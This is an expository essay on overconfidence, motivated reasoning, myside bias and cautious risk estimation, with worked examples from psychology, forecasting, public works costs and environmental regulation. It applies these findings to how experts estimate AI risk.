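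Vanity may still have a smaller effect. Grossman and Owens (2010), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, gave people imperfect but unbiased feedback about quiz scores. People who used it to estimate someone else's score were accurate on average, while those estimating their own guessed too high. Wishing for a high score could explain the difference, but so could an inflated opinion of themselves that people held before the quiz.

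### Better than the median driver

The most famous evidence of overplacement is a 1981 survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, in which 93% of American respondents rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. In *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, Don Moore considers whether they were boasting, deceiving themselves or using different definitions of skill. Boasting is unlikely, because paying people for accuracy doesn't come close to removing the effect. Different definitions are more plausible, because one driver may pride herself on never having had an accident and another on parking in tiny spaces, and each could be better than the median by her own standard.

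If overconfidence is self-deception, it should be strongest for the traits people most want to have. *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?* (Logg, Haran and Moore, 2018) tested this idea in six experiments. Motivation inflated people's ratings of themselves, but mainly when the trait or the standard was vague. Clearer definitions reduced or removed the effect. Task difficulty had a more consistent influence, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts.

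Logg and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the role of motivation. But motivation could also lead someone to choose a flattering definition, and Kunda's plausibility constraint suggests that this would happen where nobody can easily object. "A good judge of AI risk" is vague enough that an expert can meet the description in many ways. She would have less freedom to choose a flattering definition if asked how many of last year's forecasts she got right.

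### Confidence that persuades other people

Overconfidence may also help people gain status, as Anderson, Brion and colleagues proposed in 2012. They found that people who wanted status more were more overconfident. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) repeated their study and confirmed the association, which was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.19, or 0.31 with a different measure of the desire for status). The evidence that the desire for status causes overconfidence is weaker. In a further experiment, being in a competitive rather than a cooperative group increased people's desire for status but had no direct effect on their overconfidence.

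The prospect of having to persuade someone has a clearer effect. In one experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test and then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four. Half of them already knew that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. They put their chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others, even though the payment rules rewarded honest answers. Excluding one unusually modest person from the comparison group made the difference statistically insignificant, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

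Exactly half of the people in such groups are in the top two, so the average answer should have been 50%. In the first experiment, the comparison group, which expected no interview, was almost eight percentage points too confident. Expecting an interview added about four more points.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect. People who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could look for information about it, they searched in ways that favoured good news, which partly explains the effect. The extra confidence also made them more persuasive. An AI expert preparing to brief legislators or ask donors for money is in a similar position, and may become surer of her own judgment as she prepares.

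People in these experiments may have reported more confidence than they felt. Experimenters often measure belief by letting people choose between winning a prize if they did well and winning it in a lottery with known odds. Many people like to bet on themselves because it makes them feel in control, so they act as if their chances were better than they think. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence under one such method is deliberate overreporting. The intelligence-test experiment used a similar method, so the comparison group's eight points may be partly due to overreporting. The extra four points are harder to explain this way, because both groups faced the same choice.

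### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy's students also gave ranges for their own and other people's scores. They were about 90% sure of these ranges, but only 73% of them contained the true score. The share was 55% for ranges given before a quiz and 86% for those given just after it. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain these results.

People also act as if they know more than they do. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test in which guessing too high and too low carried different penalties. Someone who is unsure should lean well towards the error with the smaller penalty, but participants leaned less than their actual knowledge justified.

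Professionals are overprecise too. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) summarises research on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions about the American economy. The forecasters were 53% confident of being right but were right 23% of the time, and they showed little optimism. However, Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the forecasters' stated uncertainty was in line with their errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond. Many estimates of AI risk concern events much further ahead than that.

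*Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, offers a cognitive explanation. People know that they don't know much about a quantity, but they don't know how to turn that ignorance into a wider range. A result from *Wide of the Mark* fits this account, because people's distributions were too wide when they judged chance events with known probabilities. So people don't seem to have a general preference for narrow ranges. Their ranges become too narrow when they have to allow for gaps in their own knowledge.

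An expert may also give a narrow range to look competent, like the expert in the SRI manual who hid his doubts. This motive is hard to detect from forecasts alone. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their economic predictions too much. That fits both models in which forecasters misjudge their information and models in which they choose their forecasts strategically.

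Language models have no careers to protect, so they could provide a comparison with people. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study that will compare the stated certainty of the two groups. If the models also overstate their certainty, that would suggest that overconfidence doesn't require a motive. It wouldn't prove this, because the models learned from text by people who did have reputations to protect.

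### Optimism without a wish

Researchers often infer optimism when people say that a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Harris and Hahn argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011) that this can be a statistical artefact. Suppose five people in a hundred will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The other 95 correctly say that their risk is below average. If they all answer −1 on a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), and the five answer +3, the group's average is −0.8, which looks like optimism even though everyone is right.

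People can seem both optimistic and pessimistic about the same danger. Moore and Healy cite research in which smokers overestimated their chance of getting lung cancer but thought they were at less risk than other smokers. On their account, people tend to overestimate rare dangers because they have imperfect information, and they overestimate the risk to others more because they know less about others than about themselves.

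In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. People then learned the average person's risk and estimated their own again. They revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate (good news) than when it was higher (bad news).

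Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. One difficulty is that experimenters can mistake good news for bad. A woman might think the average risk of burglary is 30% and put her own at 20% because she lives on a quiet street. If she learns that the average is really 25%, the experimenters class this as bad news that should raise her estimate, because it is higher than 20%. But burglary is rarer than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her estimate, and they record a failure to accept bad news. If most people put their own risk below the average, more of these mistakes will affect bad news than good. Shah and colleagues compared people's revisions with what the rules of probability required, and found no optimistic updating in five experiments.

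Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry between good and bad news remained after they corrected for problems in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. In 2022, Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn found asymmetric updating even for neutral events, which people had no reason to hope for or fear, so desire can't explain that result. People may still accept good news more readily than bad, but this type of experiment can't reliably show that they do.

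### Why large projects cost more than planned

Cost and time forecasts are better evidence because the outcome eventually becomes known. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to go smoothly even when similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went badly, but they took about 56.

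These students had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. The usual explanation is a cognitive one, that people imagine the steps of their plan and neglect how long such work took before. Moore and Healy mention studies in which people overestimated how long short tasks would take, which also suggests that errors in estimating time don't always come from hope. But hope can add to them. In a later study by Buehler and colleagues, taxpayers who expected a refund were more over-optimistic about how soon they would file than those who didn't.

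Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, suspects many forecasters of deliberate deception. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he, Holm and Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine in ten projects. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, 20% for roads and 28% overall, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest errors would go in both directions and shrink with experience. They concluded that forecasters understate costs to get projects approved, which they call strategic misrepresentation.

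If the forecasters were being deceptive, their forecasts misreported what they believed, whereas the students' predictions seem to have been sincere. The figures alone can't prove deception, because sincere people can also make errors that are one-sided and persistent. The students' errors were mostly in one direction, and the football fans in Massey and colleagues' study stayed just as biased through a whole season of results. Interviews are more direct evidence of deception. In the 1980s, American transport planners told Martin Wachs that their superiors pressured them to revise forecasts that didn't support a project. Flyvbjerg's later work treats honest optimism and deception as complementary explanations, with deception more important where political pressure is strong.

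Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) challenged the size of the overruns as well as the charge of lying. They objected that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate made when the decision to build is taken. Designs are often incomplete at that point, so the cost of later additions can look like a forecasting error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defended this starting point on the grounds that decision makers relied on that estimate.

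Eliasson and Fosgerau argued in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that how projects are selected can also create overruns, even if forecasts are honest and right on average. Suppose many possible roads would each cost $100 million, and forecasters are equally likely to say $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. If the government builds only the roads with forecasts of $100 million or less, half of the roads it builds will cost 25% more than forecast, and none will cost less.

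A similar selection effect could occur with AI risk estimates. If a company releases only the systems that its experts rate as safe enough, the released systems will tend to be more dangerous than the experts estimated, even if the experts' errors are random. Underestimates of the released systems' risk would then be weak evidence that the experts wanted a release.

### Narrow ranges and shifted ranges

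Where outcomes are known, the pattern of misses helps to separate overprecision from optimism. Imagine four experts who each give 90% ranges for many quantities, such as the number of cyberattacks of various kinds next year. Assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve, so a correct 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the best guess. (The standard deviation measures how widely the possible values spread.)

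| Expert's ranges | Contain the truth | Truth is below the range | Truth is above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the correct width | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Correct width, one standard deviation too low | 74% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Half the correct width and one standard deviation too low | 40% | 3% | 57% |

The ranges of the expert who makes them too narrow contain the truth less often than those of the expert who sets them too low, but his best guesses are sound, so he only needs to double the width of his ranges. If the other expert made her ranges about 40% wider, they would contain the truth 90% of the time, but nearly all her misses would still be attacks she had underestimated, and her best guesses would be as wrong as before. The professional economic forecasters are closer to the expert with narrow ranges because they are too certain but show little optimism.

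The pattern shows the direction of an error but not its cause. Experts might give low ranges because they hope attacks will be rare, anchor on last year's figures, or are deliberately trying to reassure regulators.

A short test can also mislead. On ten questions, the expert with narrow ranges would typically miss about four, and there is a one in eight chance that four misses would all fall on the same side by luck. The questions may also not be independent. If all ten depend on how quickly AI improves, one honest misjudgment about that could put every miss on the same side.

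## Does technical skill protect an expert from motivated judgment?

Experts on AI risk are better than most people at checking a calculation or spotting a flaw in a test. This skill might correct a motivated judgment, because an expert who sees clearly what the evidence supports will find it harder to believe anything else. But it might also help the expert find better arguments for an answer they already favour. Both results would fit Kunda's plausibility constraint, since skill could make a favoured belief either harder or easier to justify.

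### Beliefs that mark membership

Much of the research on this question concerns people who want to stay on good terms with a group, rather than make money. Identity-protective cognition means assessing evidence in a way that keeps one's standing in a group that shares a view. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that this can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does him almost no harm. But if he disagrees with his friends about it, he could lose their trust, or even opportunities for work.

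Few factual questions have this power. Americans divide along party lines over gun laws, but not over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

An AI expert has a better reason than the voter to be accurate, because her estimate might influence a real decision. But an unwelcome opinion could also harm her more, because her friends, colleagues and future employers may all work in the same field.

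### One table, two topics

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Some people read that the study had tested a new skin rash cream, and others that it had compared cities that banned concealed handguns with cities that didn't. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings for half the people on each topic, which reversed the right answer.

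*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun problem with these figures. People have to work out the last column for themselves.

| Cities | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a handgun ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime went up in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one, so the table is evidence for the ban. The raw counts give the opposite impression, because crime went up in 223 of the cities with a ban and down in only 75, and it went up in only 107 of the cities without one. 59% of people got the problem wrong.

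Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% did so with the gun table. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about skin cream. On guns, liberal Democrats did better when the table favoured the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when it didn't.

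This political gap was larger among more numerate people. In the researchers' statistical model, people who got seven numeracy questions right were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly if their politics matched the right answer. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points.

Kahan and colleagues think skill helps people defend their side. In their view, numerate people stopped at their first impression when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't. Less numerate people also had a preferred answer, but often couldn't find the calculation that would have supported it.

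The evidence for this was always weaker than the evidence for the political gap itself. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Replications

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that politics affects how people read such tables, but not that numeracy makes the effect stronger. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found an effect of politics, but not that numeracy strengthened it. A 2017 guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued more generally that failures to replicate might come from small samples that didn't represent typical Americans.

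Later papers disagree about the results of a larger, preregistered test by Persson and colleagues (2021). Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, report that it found no evidence that numeracy strengthens the bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, classify its results as mixed. They count only one independent success in finding the numeracy effect, an Australian study of climate risk by Nurse and Grant (2019), *I'll See It When I Believe It*, against six failures and three mixed results.

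Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the test that Kahan and Peters had asked for. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the numbers from the original study's table for five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics.

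More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. In 2013 the gap was larger among the more numerate, though the new difference between the halves could be due to chance.

The results from Stagnaro and colleagues give good reason to doubt that skill makes the bias worse, but they don't support the hypothesis that skill reduces it either. Numerate people did better at the task, yet across the five topics they showed about as large a political gap as everyone else.

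Making evidence easier to read may protect against motivated judgment more than technical skill does. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. In two experiments, everyone saw the same table twice, with help the second time. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. The second look can't explain this difference, because people in both experiments had one.

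People may thus accept an unwelcome answer once it is clear. Evidence about AI catastrophes is seldom that clear, and an expert usually has to decide which figures to compare before she can calculate anything.

### Favouring a belief without a group

People also tend to seek, weigh and produce evidence in favour of what they already believe, which is called myside bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed their own and others' experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

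In one experiment, some participants were told that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others were told the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was real and came from the Ford. The more intelligent half of the sample was just as biased as the rest.

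Similar results came from experiments in which people wrote arguments for and against a proposal. More intelligent people tend to think of more arguments, but the extra arguments are mostly for their own side. Most of these studies used university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, so the studies could have missed a weak relationship.

Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. If everything people smoke is good for the health, and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people find it easier to accept that this argument is valid even though its conclusion is false. Stanovich and colleagues suggest that intelligent people are better at ignoring their opinions but no better at noticing when they should.

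Myside bias can occur without any pressure from a group. An engineer who has never told anyone her theory about why AI systems fail could give it up without losing a friend, but she might still judge the evidence against it too harshly. Identity protection, by contrast, depends on what other people think. If a safety researcher privately believes the danger is small while all her friends believe it is great, myside bias would push her estimate down and identity protection would push it up.

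A person and her friends usually agree, so the two biases push in the same direction and are hard to tell apart. Even the car experiment is ambiguous, because people may have been defending their country's car rather than their own opinion.

### Judges inside and outside the law

Unlike numeracy and intelligence, which are general abilities, professional training teaches people to handle a particular kind of question. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether legal training protects people from identity effects. They asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to decide two cases where the law was unclear.

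In one case, the defendants had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against leaving debris there. Some participants read that the defendants were helping immigrants, and others read that they were construction workers. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found that the immigrants' helpers had broken the law, compared with 41% for the construction workers. Those with egalitarian and communal values showed the opposite pattern, with 52% for the immigrants' helpers and 74% for the construction workers.

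The other case concerned a police officer who had passed confidential information to a family planning centre, which was either for or against abortion. The following table shows how much people's chance of finding a violation rose when that verdict suited their values, averaged across the two cases.

| Group | Number of people | Effect of values on the verdict, in percentage points | Plausible range |
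|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | −17 to 7 |

Most judges and lawyers reached the same verdicts regardless of who the defendants were. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the defendants' identity could have had a small effect on judges and a moderate one on lawyers, but both groups were clearly less affected than the public.

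Judges' and lawyers' protection from motivated judgment didn't extend beyond the law. When asked about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, they divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else. They had probably learned which features of a legal case matter, and that a defendant's politics isn't one of them, but they hadn't become impartial in general.

People are not randomly assigned to legal careers, so judges may differ from the public in ways other than their training. Law students fall between the public and the lawyers, as expected if training explains the difference, but the estimate for students is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

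Training may also protect professionals less when they work for one side. The judges and lawyers in this experiment had no client. The former Arthur Andersen auditors imagined working for a company, and their training didn't stop them from favouring it. The same may be true of the industry toxicologists.

### Political experts with one big theory

Experts who forecast political events have no agreed method comparable to the one judges use to read a statute. Philip Tetlock, who also co-wrote the article on auditors and moral seduction, collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine ideas from many sources.

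The foxes' probabilities matched events better than the hedgehogs' did. Hedgehogs made more extreme forecasts, and they did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialities. Tetlock thinks this is because knowing more about a subject gave them more material to fit into their theory. When they were wrong, they often said that they had almost been right, or that the event would still happen later. Being on the political left or right affected an expert's accuracy much less than thinking like a fox or a hedgehog.

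Tetlock's results are more relevant to AI risk than a puzzle about skin cream, because his experts were making real forecasts in their own fields. The results don't show that hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one theory, wanted that theory to be true. They may have relied on it out of habit, which would make the error cognitive rather than motivated. But some hedgehogs also had reputations to protect, and Tetlock found that experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate.

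Open-mindedness also led to errors. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many possible futures in detail, foxes were more likely than hedgehogs to give those futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

### AI researchers in opposing camps

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun has publicly dismissed that fear. All three understand the technology, so comparing their technical knowledge would not settle the disagreement.

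The disagreement also does not show that either side is biased. Skilled people can differ because they started with different beliefs or know different things. The best replication did not find that the most skilled people are the best at fooling themselves, so that theory is not a good reason to distrust the most skilled researchers.

Both camps have public positions to defend and colleagues who would notice a change of mind, so either could be biased. Each is likely to see bias more easily in the other camp than in itself, as the participants in the lawsuit experiments did.

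Technical training is likely to help more with some AI questions than others. Researchers have fairly well-established ways to test whether a system can solve a hacking puzzle. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years also depends on what criminals, companies and governments do, so a machine learning researcher who estimates it may be as far outside her training as a judge asked about the climate.

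If group loyalty influences experts' estimates, the two camps should disagree most about questions that have come to signal which camp someone belongs to, such as the chance of extinction, and least about narrow technical ones. But the chance of extinction is also harder to estimate and has less evidence behind it, so researchers with no group loyalty would probably disagree more about it too.

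## When is a cautious estimate a value judgment and not a bias?

Two experts can agree completely about a danger and still give different numbers for it. One may state her best guess, while the other states a figure so high that the truth is unlikely to be worse. The second expert is practising deliberate conservatism, because he thinks underestimating the danger would do more harm than overestimating it. Engineers do this when they design a bridge for heavier lorries than they expect to cross it.

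Montibeller and von Winterfeldt count cautious estimates among the motivational biases, since people add a safety margin only for outcomes they want to avoid. The label also makes sense for an analyst who needs a best guess, since a padded number will distort the model even if the expert had a good reason for it. But an expert who openly chooses a high figure has made a value judgment about which mistakes are worse, not an error about the world.

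### Three experts and one number

In the following invented example, three experts each give a regulator the figure of 90 for next year's AI-assisted attacks on hospitals.

| Expert | Best guess without dread | Best guess the expert holds | What the expert gives the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50 | 50 | 90 as a cautious figure, with 50 as her best guess |
| Finn | 50 | 50 | 90 as his estimate |
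| Grace | 50 | 90 | 90 as her estimate |

Eva has disclosed her safety margin, so a regulator who weighs the two errors differently can remove it. Finn may have the same values, but his report is distorted. The regulator will probably take 90 as a best guess and may add a margin of his own.

Dread has raised the number Grace sincerely expects, so her belief is distorted. (Experiments on severe outcomes leave it unclear how often this happens.) She isn't deliberately adding a safety margin, so she would still say 90 if the regulator asked her to leave one out.

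### The best report when errors have different costs

The right size for Eva's margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose each attack beyond the reported number does harm *u*, because hospitals haven't prepared for it, and each reported attack that doesn't happen does harm *o*, because they prepared for it unnecessarily. Let F(*r*) be the probability that the true number is no higher than the report *r*.

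Raising the report slightly saves *u* per unit if the true number is higher, which has probability 1 − F(r). It costs *o* per unit if the true number is lower, which has probability F(r). Eva should therefore keep raising her report until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

u × (1 − F(r)) = o × F(r), which gives F(r) = u / (u + o).

The best estimate to report is the median of the expert's probability distribution if an underestimate is as bad as an overestimate of the same size, and the 90th percentile if the underestimate is nine times as bad.

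Suppose Eva thinks every number of attacks from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Her median is then 50 and her 90th percentile is 90. The table shows the average loss from each report, counting one unit for each attack by which the report is too high.

| Report | Underestimates cost nine times as much | Both errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 25 |
| 90 | 45 | 41 |

Reporting 90 is much better for a regulator who mainly fears too little preparation, but it is the wrong number for someone who wants a best guess. The formula also assumes that the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. If the harm grew with the square of the error, equally for overestimates and underestimates, the best report would be the average of the possible values.

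A single event calls for a different approach, because it either happens or doesn't. Suppose failing to prepare for an attack that comes is nine times as bad as preparing for one that doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the attack, preparing is worthwhile when 9 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 10%. An expert who believes the probability is 15% can report 15%, because the threshold for action already accounts for the need for caution.

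### Cautious numbers multiplied together

American environmental regulators have long built caution into the estimates themselves. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised how the Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. When the agency's assessors had to choose between assumptions, they usually took the one that gave the higher risk. Some estimates assumed that a person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot near a factory. The assessors counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones. They also converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher when the data came from mice.

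Most officials knew that the final figures were upper bounds. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, far fewer knew how many cautious choices had gone into the figures or how much those choices had raised them in total.

Each cautious choice in an estimate can be defensible even when the combined result is not. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times the expected risk.

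The same thing happens with percentiles. For example, five independent factors might each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so each factor's 95th percentile is e^1.645, or about 5.2, times its median. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives e^8.225, or about 3,730, times the median of the product.

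The true 95th percentile of the product is far lower, because five independent factors are very unlikely to all be high at once. The sum of five independent logarithms has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, rather than 5, so the true 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 2.24), about 40 times the median.

| Estimate of the product | Multiple of the median | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor at its median | 1 | 50th |
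| True average | 12 | 87th |
| True 95th percentile | 40 | 95th |
| Every factor at its 95th percentile | 3,730 | 99.99th |

An assessor who wanted the 95th percentile of the product, but multiplied the 95th percentiles of the five factors, would get an estimate about 94 times too high. She would reach the true 95th percentile by setting each factor at about its 77th. The excess depends on the factors being independent. If all five always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

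### The dispute over cautious regulation

Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly object that uneven margins of caution put dangers in the wrong order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards A, the more dangerous substance.

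Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, which weights each possible risk by its probability. Suppose one chemical is known to cause cancer in 1 in 10,000 exposed people a year. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. The second has the higher upper bound, but its expected risk is half as large, at 1 in 20,000. If society thinks death from cancer is especially bad, Nichols and Zeckhauser would give each cancer death more weight in the decision without changing the estimate of its probability.

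Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* defends some of the caution. Many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail, so a figure that is probably too high may still be close to the average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, only about one in five exceeded the average level of radon, a radioactive gas. The illustration above has a similar tail, with an average 12 times its median. Such a tail is a good reason to prefer the average to the median when adding up harm, but it can't justify a figure 3,730 times the median.

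Finkel also objects that a "best estimate" contains a value judgment. The formula for Eva's report supports him, because the median is the best single number only if overestimating and underestimating are equally bad. He adds that assessments leave things out, such as chemicals people inhale from hot shower water. One research group studied about two dozen substances with usable data on both animals and people, and found that cautious predictions from the animal data agreed fairly well, on average, with human cancer rates. This is some evidence that cautious assumptions partly made up for omissions, though two dozen substances are a small basis for a general rule.

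The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) describes the EPA's standard assumptions as both scientific and policy choices. For example, unless it has better data, the agency divides a dose that is harmless to animals by ten to get one it assumes is harmless to people. The critics tend to overlook that a fixed cautious rule limits motivational bias in individual cases, because assessors who could choose new assumptions each time could tailor the result to the decision they wanted. The drawback is a known tilt toward caution in every estimate.

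The size of that lean remains a problem. The Institute of Medicine concludes that very little can be said about the uncertainty left after assessors combine many cautious assumptions, or about whether the margin is similar across substances. Its example is trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, for which estimates from different human studies differ by a factor of up to 100. An assessor using a low estimate might find no need for regulation, while one using a high estimate might recommend strict limits. The National Academies' *Synthesis and Recommendations*, a later chapter of the same work, recommends that the EPA tell the public which uncertainties an assessment contains and how they affected the decision.

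### Can scientists keep values out of their estimates?

Many scientists would say that judging which errors are worse is a job for politicians. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes the ideal behind this view, which is that non-scientific values, such as moral ones, may influence which topics scientists study but not how they assess the evidence.

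In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that nobody can live up to the ideal of value-free science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and they call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

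The obvious reply, which Jeffrey (1956) developed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence for it might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist can't judge how bad a mistake would be without knowing how the result will be used, and it may have many uses. Jeffrey therefore thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and neither accept nor reject them, although he didn't consider this a fully satisfactory account of science.

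Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid value judgments by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. This is less convincing if a probability is a degree of belief, because a person can be 80% sure of rain without first accepting a theory about how sure she is. But a number in a report usually comes from data and calculations as well as a feeling of confidence, and somebody had to decide when those were good enough to use.

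The philosopher Heather Douglas made this version of the argument much stronger by examining choices that researchers make before they estimate any probability. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while excluding them leads to more missed dangers. AI risk modellers face a similar choice because, as Jackson and colleagues note, it is often hard to tell how far an AI system, rather than the people using it, was responsible for an incident. A modeller who counts every doubtful case will start from a higher base rate than one who counts none.

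Gregor Betz, another philosopher, replies that scientists can avoid such value judgments by hedging. A pathologist, for example, can report one tumour count that includes the borderline slides and another that excludes them. If a claim is hedged enough to be beyond reasonable doubt, scientists can accept it without judging which error is worse. This works well for a few disputed slides but less well for a model with dozens of disputed choices. A range that covers all of them may be too wide to guide anyone, and the modeller must then decide which possibilities to leave out.

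Jeffrey and Betz are right that experts can leave most of the weighing of errors to others by giving a whole range of possibilities with probabilities attached. Douglas is right that some value judgments will remain in the data and the definitions. She also helps to separate caution from bias by arguing that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but should never replace evidence. Eva demands more evidence before she will plan for fewer than 90 attacks. If she concluded that there will be 90 because any lower number would weaken the case for regulation, she would be treating a wish as evidence.

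### Caution in the other direction

A conservative estimate of risk is usually a high one in toxicology but may be a low one in climate science. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate dangers because their profession values restraint and they fear seeming alarmist. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama".

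Part of the evidence comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. But the panel's first report had overestimated both warming and the rate of sea-level rise.

Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview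 that IPCC scientists often expected worse climate outcomes than they published. If he is right, the published estimates were distorted reports of what the scientists believed.

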